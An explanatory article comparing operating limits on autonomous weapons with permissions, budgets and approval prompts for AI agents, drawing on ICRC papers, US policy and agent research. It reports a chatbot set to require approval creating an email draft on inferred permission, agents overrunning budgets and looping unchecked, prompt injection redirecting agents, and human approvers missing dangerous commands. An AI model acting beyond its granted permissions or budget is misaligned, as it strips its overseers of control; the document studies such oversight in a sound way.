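# Limits on targets, time, area and scale as a way to control autonomous weapons and AI agents

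## What operating limits are and how they differ from supervision

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces already use some. Air defence systems on warships fire at incoming missiles, launchers on tanks knock down rockets in flight, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a target, can strike radars that no person specifically chose. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and draft reports. Autonomous weapons and AI agents pose the same control problem, because the person who starts one does not know exactly what it will do.

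People can keep control of a system by supervising it while it runs, either approving its acts or watching it. They can also set limits beforehand on what it may act on, where and for how long it may operate, how much it may do, and in what setting. These restrictions are operating limits. The full set that applies to one system for one use is its operating envelope, and the person or organisation that decides them is the limit-setter.

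In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to develop international humanitarian law (the laws of war), proposed limits of this kind for autonomous weapons. By then, states had discussed these weapons for seven years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Software engineers now limit AI agents in similar ways, including with permissions, spending caps and expiring credentials (digital proofs, such as access tokens, that let the holder use a system).

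### Why the user does not know the exact acts

An autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, which is a generalised description such as a radar signature or a shape. The person who launches the weapon settles on the description, but what happens after launch determines which object is struck, and exactly when and where. The ICRC suggests distinguishing autonomous weapons from others by asking whether a person chooses the specific target. A gunner who sees a tank and fires a guided missile at it has chosen that target, whereas one who releases a munition against anything shaped like a tank has not. An autonomous weapon doesn't need advanced software, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts ordinary mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

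With an AI agent, the user states a goal and the model works out the steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and gives several reasons why these steps are hard to predict. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same request can produce different actions on different runs. They can take arbitrary actions. They also cannot cleanly separate instructions from data, so a sentence planted in a web page or an email can redirect them, an attack called prompt injection.

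Users know less about what an AI agent will do than about what a munition will do. A munition can only strike, so the user is unsure only of what it will strike, when and where. An agent that controls a whole computer might delete a file, send an email or buy something, so the user doesn't even know what kind of action it will take.

### The five limits on a weapon

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches two loitering munitions, each able to strike once, and restricts them to military radar targets, 30 minutes of operation, a 10 by 10 kilometre box, two strikes in total and an area without civilians. Each restriction belongs to one of the five kinds the ICRC listed.

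The limit on type of target fixes what the weapon may strike. Military radars, tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves. A hotel where troops are sleeping is a lawful target only because of its present use, and it may stop being one when the troops leave. The limit differs from the target profile, which is the set of measurements the weapon uses to represent the target. A person may set the limit as "military radars", but other objects can also match the measurements that stand for them. In an ICRC example, a car or a bus triggers a profile that its designers meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers.

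Duration is the time during which the weapon may strike without further human approval. In the example, the munitions must stop seeking targets after half an hour. Area is the space within which they may apply force, here 100 square kilometres. Doubling each side of the box to 20 kilometres would quadruple the ground that the commander has to know about. Scale is the number of strikes or the amount of force, and the commander limits it by launching only two munitions.

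Situation of use covers the conditions around the weapon, above all whether civilians are present. It is unusual among the listed limits because these munitions carry no sensor that could check those conditions, so people have to establish and maintain them. They may choose a stretch of sea far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, or put up fences and warning signs and declare an exclusion zone.

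The five limits reduce the number of possible strikes, but the commander still cannot know which radar a munition will hit or exactly when. The reduction matters legally because, in the ICRC's reading, users must assess beforehand every strike that could occur over the whole area and period.

### The same limits on an AI agent

Now suppose a firm uses an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. The same five kinds of limit apply, though some apply less directly than others. The figures are again invented.

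| Kind of limit | Two loitering munitions | Agent that merges customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Military radars only | Search and merge tools, on the customer table only; no email or payment tools |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Credential expires after two hours |
| Area | A box of 10 by 10 km | The database server; no open internet |
| Scale | Two strikes | 200 merges and $20 of computing |
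| Situation of use | No civilians present | A copy of the database, not the live one |

The top row must specify more for the agent than for the munitions, because it has to cover the kind of act as well as the object. An agent that may read the customer table poses a different risk from one that may also write to it. Engineers usually set the limits in this row by least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a more detailed version, in which the platform holds a policy on which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and with what inputs. For instance, the merge tool might accept two customer numbers but reject a command to merge everything.

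For an AI agent, "area" means the systems it can reach over a network rather than a geographical region. A server on another continent may be easier to reach than a locked machine in the same room.

*RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access to tools, distinguishes a limit on the scale of one action from a limit on the total across all actions. A cap of $50 on each payment does little if the agent may make ten thousand payments. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system whose team had set no budget or stopping condition. In late 2025, two of its agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification and ran undetected for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

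Ye and Tan propose a formal contract that fixes the skills an agent may use, a budget for each resource and a duration. The run ends when any one budget is used up or the time runs out, even if other budgets remain. The munitions' envelope works the same way, so if both munitions strike in the fourth minute, the operation ends then.

The last row is the agent's closest equivalent to an area without civilians, because a bad merge on a copy of the database harms no customer. The protection lasts only until someone loads the result back into the live system. That changes the setting, so the firm needs to reconsider the other four limits.

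### Per-action approval and live supervision

An operating limit sets in advance whether a whole class of acts is allowed. Human involvement during operation deals with what the system is actually doing. Under per-action approval, a person must agree to each consequential act before the system performs it. Under live supervision, a person watches the system while it runs and can stop it, but does not approve each act.

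In 2021 the ICRC reported that operators supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and could intervene to authorise, override, veto or deactivate them. It also described remote-controlled "sentry guns" at some borders and bases, which select human targets on their own but, as far as it knew, fired only when a user authorised it. Under the definition given above, a weapon that needs a person's approval for each strike is not an autonomous weapon, so these guns fall outside the category in that mode, though a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could put them back in it. The term "AI agent" has no such condition, and it still covers a system that asks permission at every step.

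In the manual mode of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the program pauses before a command that needs approval and shows it to the user, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can approve just that command, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again about commands of that form. The second option saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, so the user has moved from approving a command to setting an operating limit, perhaps without noticing. Many operating limits on agents probably begin this way, as an answer to one prompt rather than as a plan.

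Operating limits and supervision can vary independently. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's action-space (the range of things it can do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). An agent that can search and read every file without asking, but cannot write to any, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. If it could also change files but needed a person's approval at each step, it would have a larger action-space and less autonomy. At the most autonomous of the framework's four levels, the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. An audit is useful, but it is not live supervision because it happens too late to stop the agent's actions.

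Product labels do not always match these distinctions. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. The chatbot said it had inferred permission from their request, and they concluded that an AI reviewer had sometimes taken the user's place. A model that judges each action as it comes up provides neither human approval nor a limit fixed in advance. Research terminology also blurs these distinctions, as when *Beyond Training* uses "action permissions" to cover both written policies and per-action approval.

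### Enforced and instructed limits

Limits on AI agents can also be enforced or instructed. An enforced limit comes from hardware or software outside the AI model, and the model cannot waive it. An instructed limit is an instruction to the model, and it holds only if the model obeys. For example, the firm sets an instructed limit when it tells its agent to merge no more than 200 records. The database can enforce that limit by counting the merges and rejecting the 201st.

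Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes this distinction. The program enforces the permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt or in a project's guidance file "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the program allows. The program looks first for a rule that denies the action, then for one that requires asking, then for one that allows it, and it stops at the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot make an exception to a broad ban.

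Some designs use both kinds. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) presents AgentWarden, a system that gives an agent a text file listing the tools for the session. For a summarising task, the file lists four tools. AgentWarden also puts the remaining tools on a deny list, which blocks them even if the model's reasoning leads it to try one.

One reason for not relying on words alone is that language models often overran a stated budget when the budget was tight, according to earlier work cited by Ye and Tan. They propose an outside monitor that adds up consumption after each action and halts the run at the threshold. An enforced limit can still be exceeded between checks, and this monitor can't count how much a call to the model consumes until the call is finished. In one trial, it stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers meter use, after the agent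 had consumed 56,000.

The ICRC similarly distinguishes between technical and doctrinal limits on weapons. Guidance software that ends the search at the edge of the permitted area is a technical limit and works as an enforced one. A standing order never to launch near a town is a doctrinal limit. Like an instructed limit, it is expressed in words, but it is addressed to a commander, who can be held accountable for disobeying it, rather than to the weapon.

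### Limits with supervision, and limits in place of it

The ICRC asked states to regulate autonomous weapons by combining limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation with requirements for effective human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Its 2026 paper keeps that combination and adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

The ICRC's position does not support the separate, stronger claim that well-chosen limits make supervision unnecessary. Something close to that claim appears in software practice, where a limit on the agent's environment can replace user approval. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code turn off permission prompts entirely, but advises doing so only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

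There are four positions on what operating limits can achieve. The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons need both limits and human supervision. Others hold that limits set in advance can replace supervision. A third position is that limits are not enough for some uses, and the ICRC takes this view of weapons that target people. Some states think national measures are enough and would leave the limits to governments and their commanders.

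## The Red Cross position that limits and supervision are both needed

In 2015 the ICRC began urging states to agree limits on autonomous weapons. For six years it left open whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it endorsed binding law and set out what that law should contain.

It recommended two prohibitions. One covers autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The other covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. States should regulate all remaining autonomous weapons, including through a combination of:

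- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
- limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack
- limits on situations of use, such as allowing only those without civilians or civilian objects
- requirements that let people supervise the weapon effectively, step in promptly and switch it off

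Both prohibitions apply however tightly a weapon's operation is limited. If a weapon is unpredictable, a commander cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike, and so cannot tell whether a limit of half an hour or a ten-kilometre box is tight enough. In October 2025 the ICRC named weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. The ICRC objects to weapons that target people on both ethical and legal grounds. A soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection from attack within seconds, and no target profile can capture all the ways this happens.

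### Limits drawn from existing practice

The ICRC based the restrictions on how armed forces were already using air defences, tank protection systems and anti-radar munitions. It reported in 2021 that most autonomous weapons ran in autonomous mode only for short periods, and that many were fixed in place. Armed forces used them mainly against military objects, and either kept them away from civilians or kept civilians away from them. There were humanitarian, legal, ethical and military reasons for this restraint. The military reason is that a weapon that fires at whatever matches a profile can also hit its own side.

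Armed forces give up little by accepting rules that follow existing practice. But that practice is weaker evidence that the same rules would work for other weapons. A ship's air defence fires at incoming missiles, often over open water and with a crew close by, whereas a loitering munition flies out and searches for targets. The ICRC conceded in October 2025 that the existing conditions of use were not uniformly effective. It wanted rules soon because it expected armed forces to use autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. In its view, the most successful weapons treaties banned weapons that no army had yet fielded, such as blinding lasers.

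### The three types of control

The combination goes back to a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which brought experts together for a workshop in June 2019. Reporting on the project, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three types:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, its area and time of operation, and its effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms.
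- Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the weapon's reach, for instance with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

The 2021 recommendation includes the same kinds of control. It limits targets, duration, area and scale, which are controls on parameters, and it limits situations of use, which is a control on the environment.

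The experts at the workshop disagreed about why human control is needed. Some thought that better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties, so that more sophisticated weapons would need less control from their users. Others held that the law requires judgement from the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever the weapon can do. Both groups accepted the three types of control as a minimum, so the case for combining them does not depend on predicting how good the weapons will become. This agreement may not last, though, because experts who see the controls as a remedy for poor technology would presumably drop some of them as the technology improves.

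Boulanin and colleagues concluded that all three types of control would probably have to work together in any scenario, because each fails in a different way. Limits on parameters cannot replace a person's judgement about a changing situation, and the researchers doubted that such limits alone would be enough in most combat. Barriers and exclusion zones work at sea or around a fenced compound, but are hard to maintain where many civilians live. Supervision depends on human attention, which is unreliable.

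Boulanin and colleagues wrote that people who supervise a dependable machine tend to stop checking it. If a machine often gives false alarms, its supervisors may ignore it when it is right, and they gave the USS *Vincennes*'s destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example. Someone who has had nothing to do for hours may also fail to grasp an emergency in time to act. Boulanin and colleagues blamed this problem for two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which American Patriot air defences fired on friendly forces. The commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

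Good supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. If each of the two loitering munitions in the earlier example counts as a vehicle with one payload, the commander needs five people. With twenty munitions, the commander would need 41. Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because a few people can run many of them, so a force that followed the formula would lose much of that advantage.

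When one type of control is weak, the others need to be stronger. For example, an enemy may jam the radio link a supervisor would use to intervene, so the user should prepare for that with tighter limits on targets and a fail-safe. When many missiles attack a ship at once, the crew has too little time to judge each one, so they need stricter control over the weapon's parameters and surroundings.

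Boulanin and colleagues allowed some exceptions to supervision. They thought the law seemed to require it in "all but the most static and predictable" environments. In some narrow cases, a weapon that attacks only objects might not need supervision, as long as the other controls made the user sufficiently certain that no protected person or object was at risk.

### Why every possible strike has to be lawful

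The ICRC's October 2025 paper contains the fullest legal argument for the limits. It starts from the premise that the laws of war bind people, not weapons. Whoever plans or launches an attack must judge whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and what precautions are feasible. These judgements depend on the circumstances of each attack.

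A gunner who fires at a tank can make these judgements about that tank at that moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them before activation, about strikes the weapon might carry out.

The ICRC concludes that users must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whoever or whatever might trigger them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes in circumstances that they can reasonably foresee. The limits are meant to keep the number of possible outcomes small, because otherwise a person could not make this judgment.

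The commander with the two munitions would have to ask what else in those 100 square kilometres the sensor could mistake for a military radar. The commander would also have to ask whether civilians might enter the box during the half hour, or already live next to a radar the commander doesn't know about. If the commander can't answer these questions for the whole box, then by the ICRC's argument the commander should choose a smaller box, a shorter flight or a different weapon.

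One step in this reasoning is open to dispute, because many of the rules apply to "attacks" and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC holds that each selection and engagement is a separate attack, but that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It points out that the treaty rules on mines already impose several duties when someone lays a mine. Boulanin and colleagues reached the same view by arguing that activation puts anything in the area that fits the profile in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't found it yet. If the attack began only at detection, no person would be making a decision at that moment, and it would be hard to say who was supposed to have applied the law.

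No weapon could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because every sensor makes some mistakes. The ICRC softens it by referring to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and to a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. It gives no acceptable error rate and maintains that such judgements are hard to reduce to numbers. Two careful commanders could therefore disagree about whether the same limits are tight enough.

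In 2021 the ICRC rejected the argument, made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that machines may obey the law better than frightened or tired soldiers. It said this is the wrong comparison because a person launches the weapon in either case. The comparison should be between people who pick their targets and people who don't. The ICRC also said that autonomy makes the effects of an attack even harder for a commander to foresee. This is convincing about what the user knows at launch, but it doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons would harm more civilians, since a sensor close to the target might detect something that a distant gunner would miss.

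### Targets that stay lawful

Much of the argument depends on the type of target, because the user has to classify the target before the weapon finds it. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

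A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front meets this test because of its use, and only while that use lasts. If a commander launches a munition against trucks of that model while the soldiers are on board, twenty minutes later the soldiers may have climbed down and the owner may be driving home. The truck is now a civilian object, but the sensor cannot detect the change because the truck has the same shape and heat signature and still matches the target profile.

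Objects that are military by purpose, meaning their intended future use, are similarly difficult. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may be a lawful target, but the user has to work out what the enemy intends, and the ICRC considers the clues too varied for a general profile. A military radar contributes to military action because of what it is, so its status is much less likely to change between launch and strike.

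Military objectives by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off. A weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Better sensors might reduce such mistakes, but they would not prevent a strike on a truck that has been returned to its civilian owner, because the weapon would recognise the vehicle correctly and only its legal status would have changed.

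The ICRC claims only that restricting weapons to military objectives by nature lowers the risk. Destroying a radar must still offer a military advantage at the time of the strike, and a tank's crew may surrender without changing how the tank looks. So weapons restricted this way also need limits on time and place.

### Why proportionality needs limits on area, time and number of strikes

Even a strike on a military radar can be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on place and time. The assessment for a radar on an empty hill differs from that for an identical radar beside a clinic, and the assessment for the hill changes if a column of refugees stops there for the night.

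The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the comparison for every place where a target might turn up and for the whole time the weapon is active. A limit on area reduces the number of places to consider. A limit on duration leaves less time for the facts behind the comparison to go out of date. A limit on the number of strikes caps the harm if the comparison proves wrong. The ICRC considers the comparison hardest to make in cities, where military and civilian objects stand close together and a strike on infrastructure can cause harm well beyond the blast. This is one reason it wants autonomous weapons used only in places without civilians.

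The user may also want to judge the proportionality of several strikes together. Some states maintain that the military advantage of an attack is the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve one aim, such as a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. But it insists that the whole must be "a finite event with defined limits", and that each unrelated strike must be proportionate on its own. This reasoning would be very hard to apply to a weapon with no limit on its time or number of strikes, because the user could not say where the attack ended.

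### Why limits do not replace a supervisor

After launching an attack, the attacker must still do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The ICRC takes this to show that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own. A limit set beforehand can reflect only what the person setting it knew at the time. If a school bus drives into the permitted area ten minutes into the attack, someone has to notice and intervene.

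Engineers could build some of this into the weapon, with a sensor that keeps it from firing or a timer that shuts it down. The ICRC says that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions, but they still matter when a commander chooses a weapon. If two autonomous weapons would do the job and the operator can stop only one of them, the law may require the commander to use that one.

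A commander also cannot excuse failing to take a precaution by saying that the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would have allowed time to intervene or warn civilians, and using it was feasible, the commander may have been obliged to use it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that designers may need to make autonomous systems work at human speed. This would be hard to apply to missile defence, where speed is the reason for having an autonomous weapon. However, the duty covers only feasible precautions, and the ICRC counts military considerations when judging what is feasible.

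Limits and supervision also support each other. The ICRC explained in 2021 that limits on targets, time, space, force and situation help the user follow events as they happen and preserve a practical chance to step in. It did not spell out how each limit does this, but the connections are fairly clear. If a weapon may attack only radars, for example, the supervisor knows that an attack on anything else is a mistake. A short operation ends before the supervisor's attention fades, and a few cameras or a surveillance drone can cover a small area. A cap on the number of weapons and strikes keeps the workload manageable for a small team. Where no civilians are present, fewer events call for a quick decision, and any vehicle that appears stands out.

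Relaxing one limit may therefore weaken supervision, even if the operator's equipment stays the same. If the two munitions flew for twelve hours over a whole province, the operator would still have a screen and a stop button, but would have far less chance of using them in time.

### When supervision is not feasible

Between 2021 and 2025 the ICRC tightened some parts of its recommendation and qualified another.

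| Restriction | May 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Limits, "such as" to military objectives by nature | Military objectives by nature only |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on all three, including the number of engagements |
| Situation of use | Limits, "such as" to situations without civilians | Only situations without civilians or civilian objects |
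| Supervision | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | The same, "to the maximum extent feasible"; otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The ICRC turned its examples of limits on targets and situations into requirements. It also made an exception for cases where supervision is not feasible. In those cases, it says, the weapon must have an effective mechanism that destroys it or makes it harmless, and a backup that stops it from working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

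This exception could be broad. The ICRC had itself listed the ability to keep attacking when an enemy jams communications among the military benefits that supporters claim for autonomous weapons. Remote supervision fails under jamming, so control would depend on the limits and the self-destruct mechanism. Self-destruction keeps a munition from lying in a field for years, but it doesn't prevent a wrong strike while the weapon is still operating.

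The ICRC's position still falls some way short of saying that limits can replace supervision. An unsupervised weapon would remain subject to all the other restrictions, and its user would have to choose a different weapon if that was feasible and would spare civilians. But that duty depends heavily on what counts as "feasible", and in the middle of an operation, the commander who wants to use the weapon will usually decide that.

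### What the ICRC has since changed and defended

In December 2025 the ICRC reissued the October paper with an executive summary and editorial changes. The legal argument and the recommendations stayed the same, but in the summary the ICRC warns of "recent trends towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what" armed forces may use these weapons. In October it had written that time was running out to regulate autonomous weapons before they were developed and used in conflicts. In the new edition it warns instead that emerging patterns "may become difficult to reverse". The change suggests that the ICRC thought armed forces had already begun to loosen the limits. If so, its case for the limits loses some support, because it had argued partly that armed forces already followed them.

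By August 2026 the ICRC was defending the limit on targets, which the UN expert group on autonomous weapons had included in earlier versions of its draft but then dropped. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepts the draft as a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations in 2027. It asks states to keep the draft's requirement for human judgement and control, and its ban on using these weapons where the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also proposes two additions.

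One proposed limit would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The other would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, along with those whose target profile represents people. The ban's wording is similar to the ICRC's description of anti-personnel mines, so it would cover a crude device as well as one with facial recognition.

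The ICRC supports the restriction on targets with the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Without the restriction, a commander could launch a weapon against buses of that type and would have to rely on the other controls to protect the passengers. A short time limit would make a change of use less likely, and a supervisor might notice one, but only if they could see some sign of who was on board.

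## The position that limits set in advance can replace supervision

On this view, a person controls an autonomous system by deciding beforehand what it may do, and doesn't need to watch it or approve its acts afterwards. Most people already trust some machines this way. A fuse, for example, works without anyone watching it, and is more reliable than a person told to cut the current when the wires get hot. Supporters argue that choosing the limits is itself a way to control the system, and that a supervisor often adds little.

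### Control in the wider loop

Writers on autonomous weapons often classify them by a person's place in the "loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. A person in the loop selects the target, though a missile may then guide itself to it. A person on the loop lets the weapon select targets but can intervene. A person out of the loop cannot stop the attack after activating the weapon. The Israeli Harpy, for example, leaves people out of the loop. It flies a search pattern over a set area for a set time and attacks radars that meet preset criteria.

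Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, thought this picture left out most of what people do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (AIV and CAVV, 2015), they called the weapon's own part, selecting and attacking targets, the narrow loop. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the operation and consider the consequences for civilians. The people who launch a Harpy are outside the narrow loop, but they have already fixed the type of target, the time and the area in the wider loop.

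The councils argued that such a weapon "does not make any decisions", because it only follows rules that people wrote and responds to signals from its sensors. A commander therefore makes the definitive decision to use force when deploying and activating the weapon, rather than just before it strikes. In the Second World War, German crews likewise made their decision when they fired a torpedo that would run for 400 metres, switch on its microphones and then steer towards the sound of a ship's propeller.

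A commander planning an attack usually has more time to decide than an operator watching a screen, and can ask other people to check the intelligence. But deciding in advance is also harder. The councils said the commander must know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors, and whether its settings leave room for attacks on false targets. A commander who sets limits without knowing these things doesn't have much control.

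AIV and CAVV also held that meaningful human control is always essential when armed forces deploy autonomous weapons. According to the AIV's *Government response to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the councils concluded in a follow-up report in December 2021 that armed forces cannot deploy fully autonomous weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law. This probably doesn't rule out the Harpy, because in 2015, when the Harpy was already in service, the councils had discussed fully autonomous weapons as a possible long-term development.

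Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the Dutch approach overly permissive, and thought that most attempts to define human control went wrong by applying one formula to every weapon and use. The charge of permissiveness is fair, because someone plans almost every attack. A commander who sends a munition over a whole province for a week is in the wider loop as much as one who sends it over a single ridge for ten minutes. The idea of the wider loop identifies when people exercise control, but it doesn't show how much control is enough, which depends on how tight the limits are.

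### Directive 3000.09

The United States has written a version of this position into military policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", and the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version didn't either.

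Instead, the directive requires limits on time and place. Testing must give the department sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The directive doesn't set a maximum time or area, so the people planning each operation have to choose the limits.

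Under this rule, the two loitering munitions from the earlier example could search for radars for half an hour without consulting anyone. If one was still pursuing a radar when the time ran out, it would have to break off or ask to continue. The rule requires human involvement only when a weapon reaches a limit, and designers can avoid even that by having the weapon stop.

The department still considers supervision when it decides which weapons need special approval. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks. It applies only if the weapon selects objects rather than people and an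 operator can intervene. An unsupervised weapon in the same role would need the senior officials' approval.

The department can approve a weapon that operates without a supervisor, but it scrutinizes the weapon more closely beforehand. Part of that scrutiny concerns the limits themselves, because officials must review an approved weapon again if its intended targets or environments change substantially. This advance control is more demanding than having a commander choose a box on a map, since several people have to agree to it and the department has to test the weapon under realistic conditions.

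The rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. The provisions described here date from January 2023 and were still in place when the White House ordered the update.

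### Jamming, speed and numbers

One practical reason armed forces want weapons that work without a supervisor is that an enemy can jam the radio link. If a weapon must have live supervision, it can't attack when the link is down. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the V2U can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

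However, jamming doesn't always force people to give up the choice of target. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens, while software on each drone could keep it on course if it lost the signal. The argument from jamming is therefore strongest for weapons that must search for targets nobody has seen.

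Speed is a better-established reason for relying on limits set in advance. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates and the Patriot missile system can select incoming threats by themselves, and AIV and CAVV accepted that the systems' operators may be unable to step in before a wrong engagement. The operators can still shut the system down afterwards, or intervene if the software malfunctions or someone hacks it. Advance limits are therefore needed to prevent the first mistake, since a supervisor may only be in time to prevent a second.

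Critics of military AI instead see speed as a cause for worry, and warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The argument from speed applies much better to defence against missiles than to attacks whose timing the attacker chooses, because a ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile, but an army planning a strike on a building can often take longer.

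The third difficulty is the number of systems. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, and its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The arms maker Anduril already advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator.

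Suppose one operator supervises 20 munitions that each fly for 30 minutes. Dividing attention equally, the operator can give each munition 90 seconds. With 100 munitions, that falls to 18 seconds, which is hardly enough to look at the surroundings of one possible target.

The number of munitions is a weaker reason to forgo supervision than jamming or speed, because the force launching them could send fewer or assign more operators. Anduril's Altius drones have the technical ability to attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security. Supporters of large drone forces can argue that an army that pays for one supervisor per drone will lose to an army that doesn't. This argument about competition doesn't show that the unsupervised drones are under adequate control.

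### People approve almost everything

Software engineers have a similar problem, because a programming agent that asks before every command may ask its user hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent requests also make it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Engineers who favour enforced limits add that the approvals provide little safety, since people approve nearly everything.

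The main evidence is that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many.

To find out how attentive people are, Anthropic ran a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

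The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
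|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

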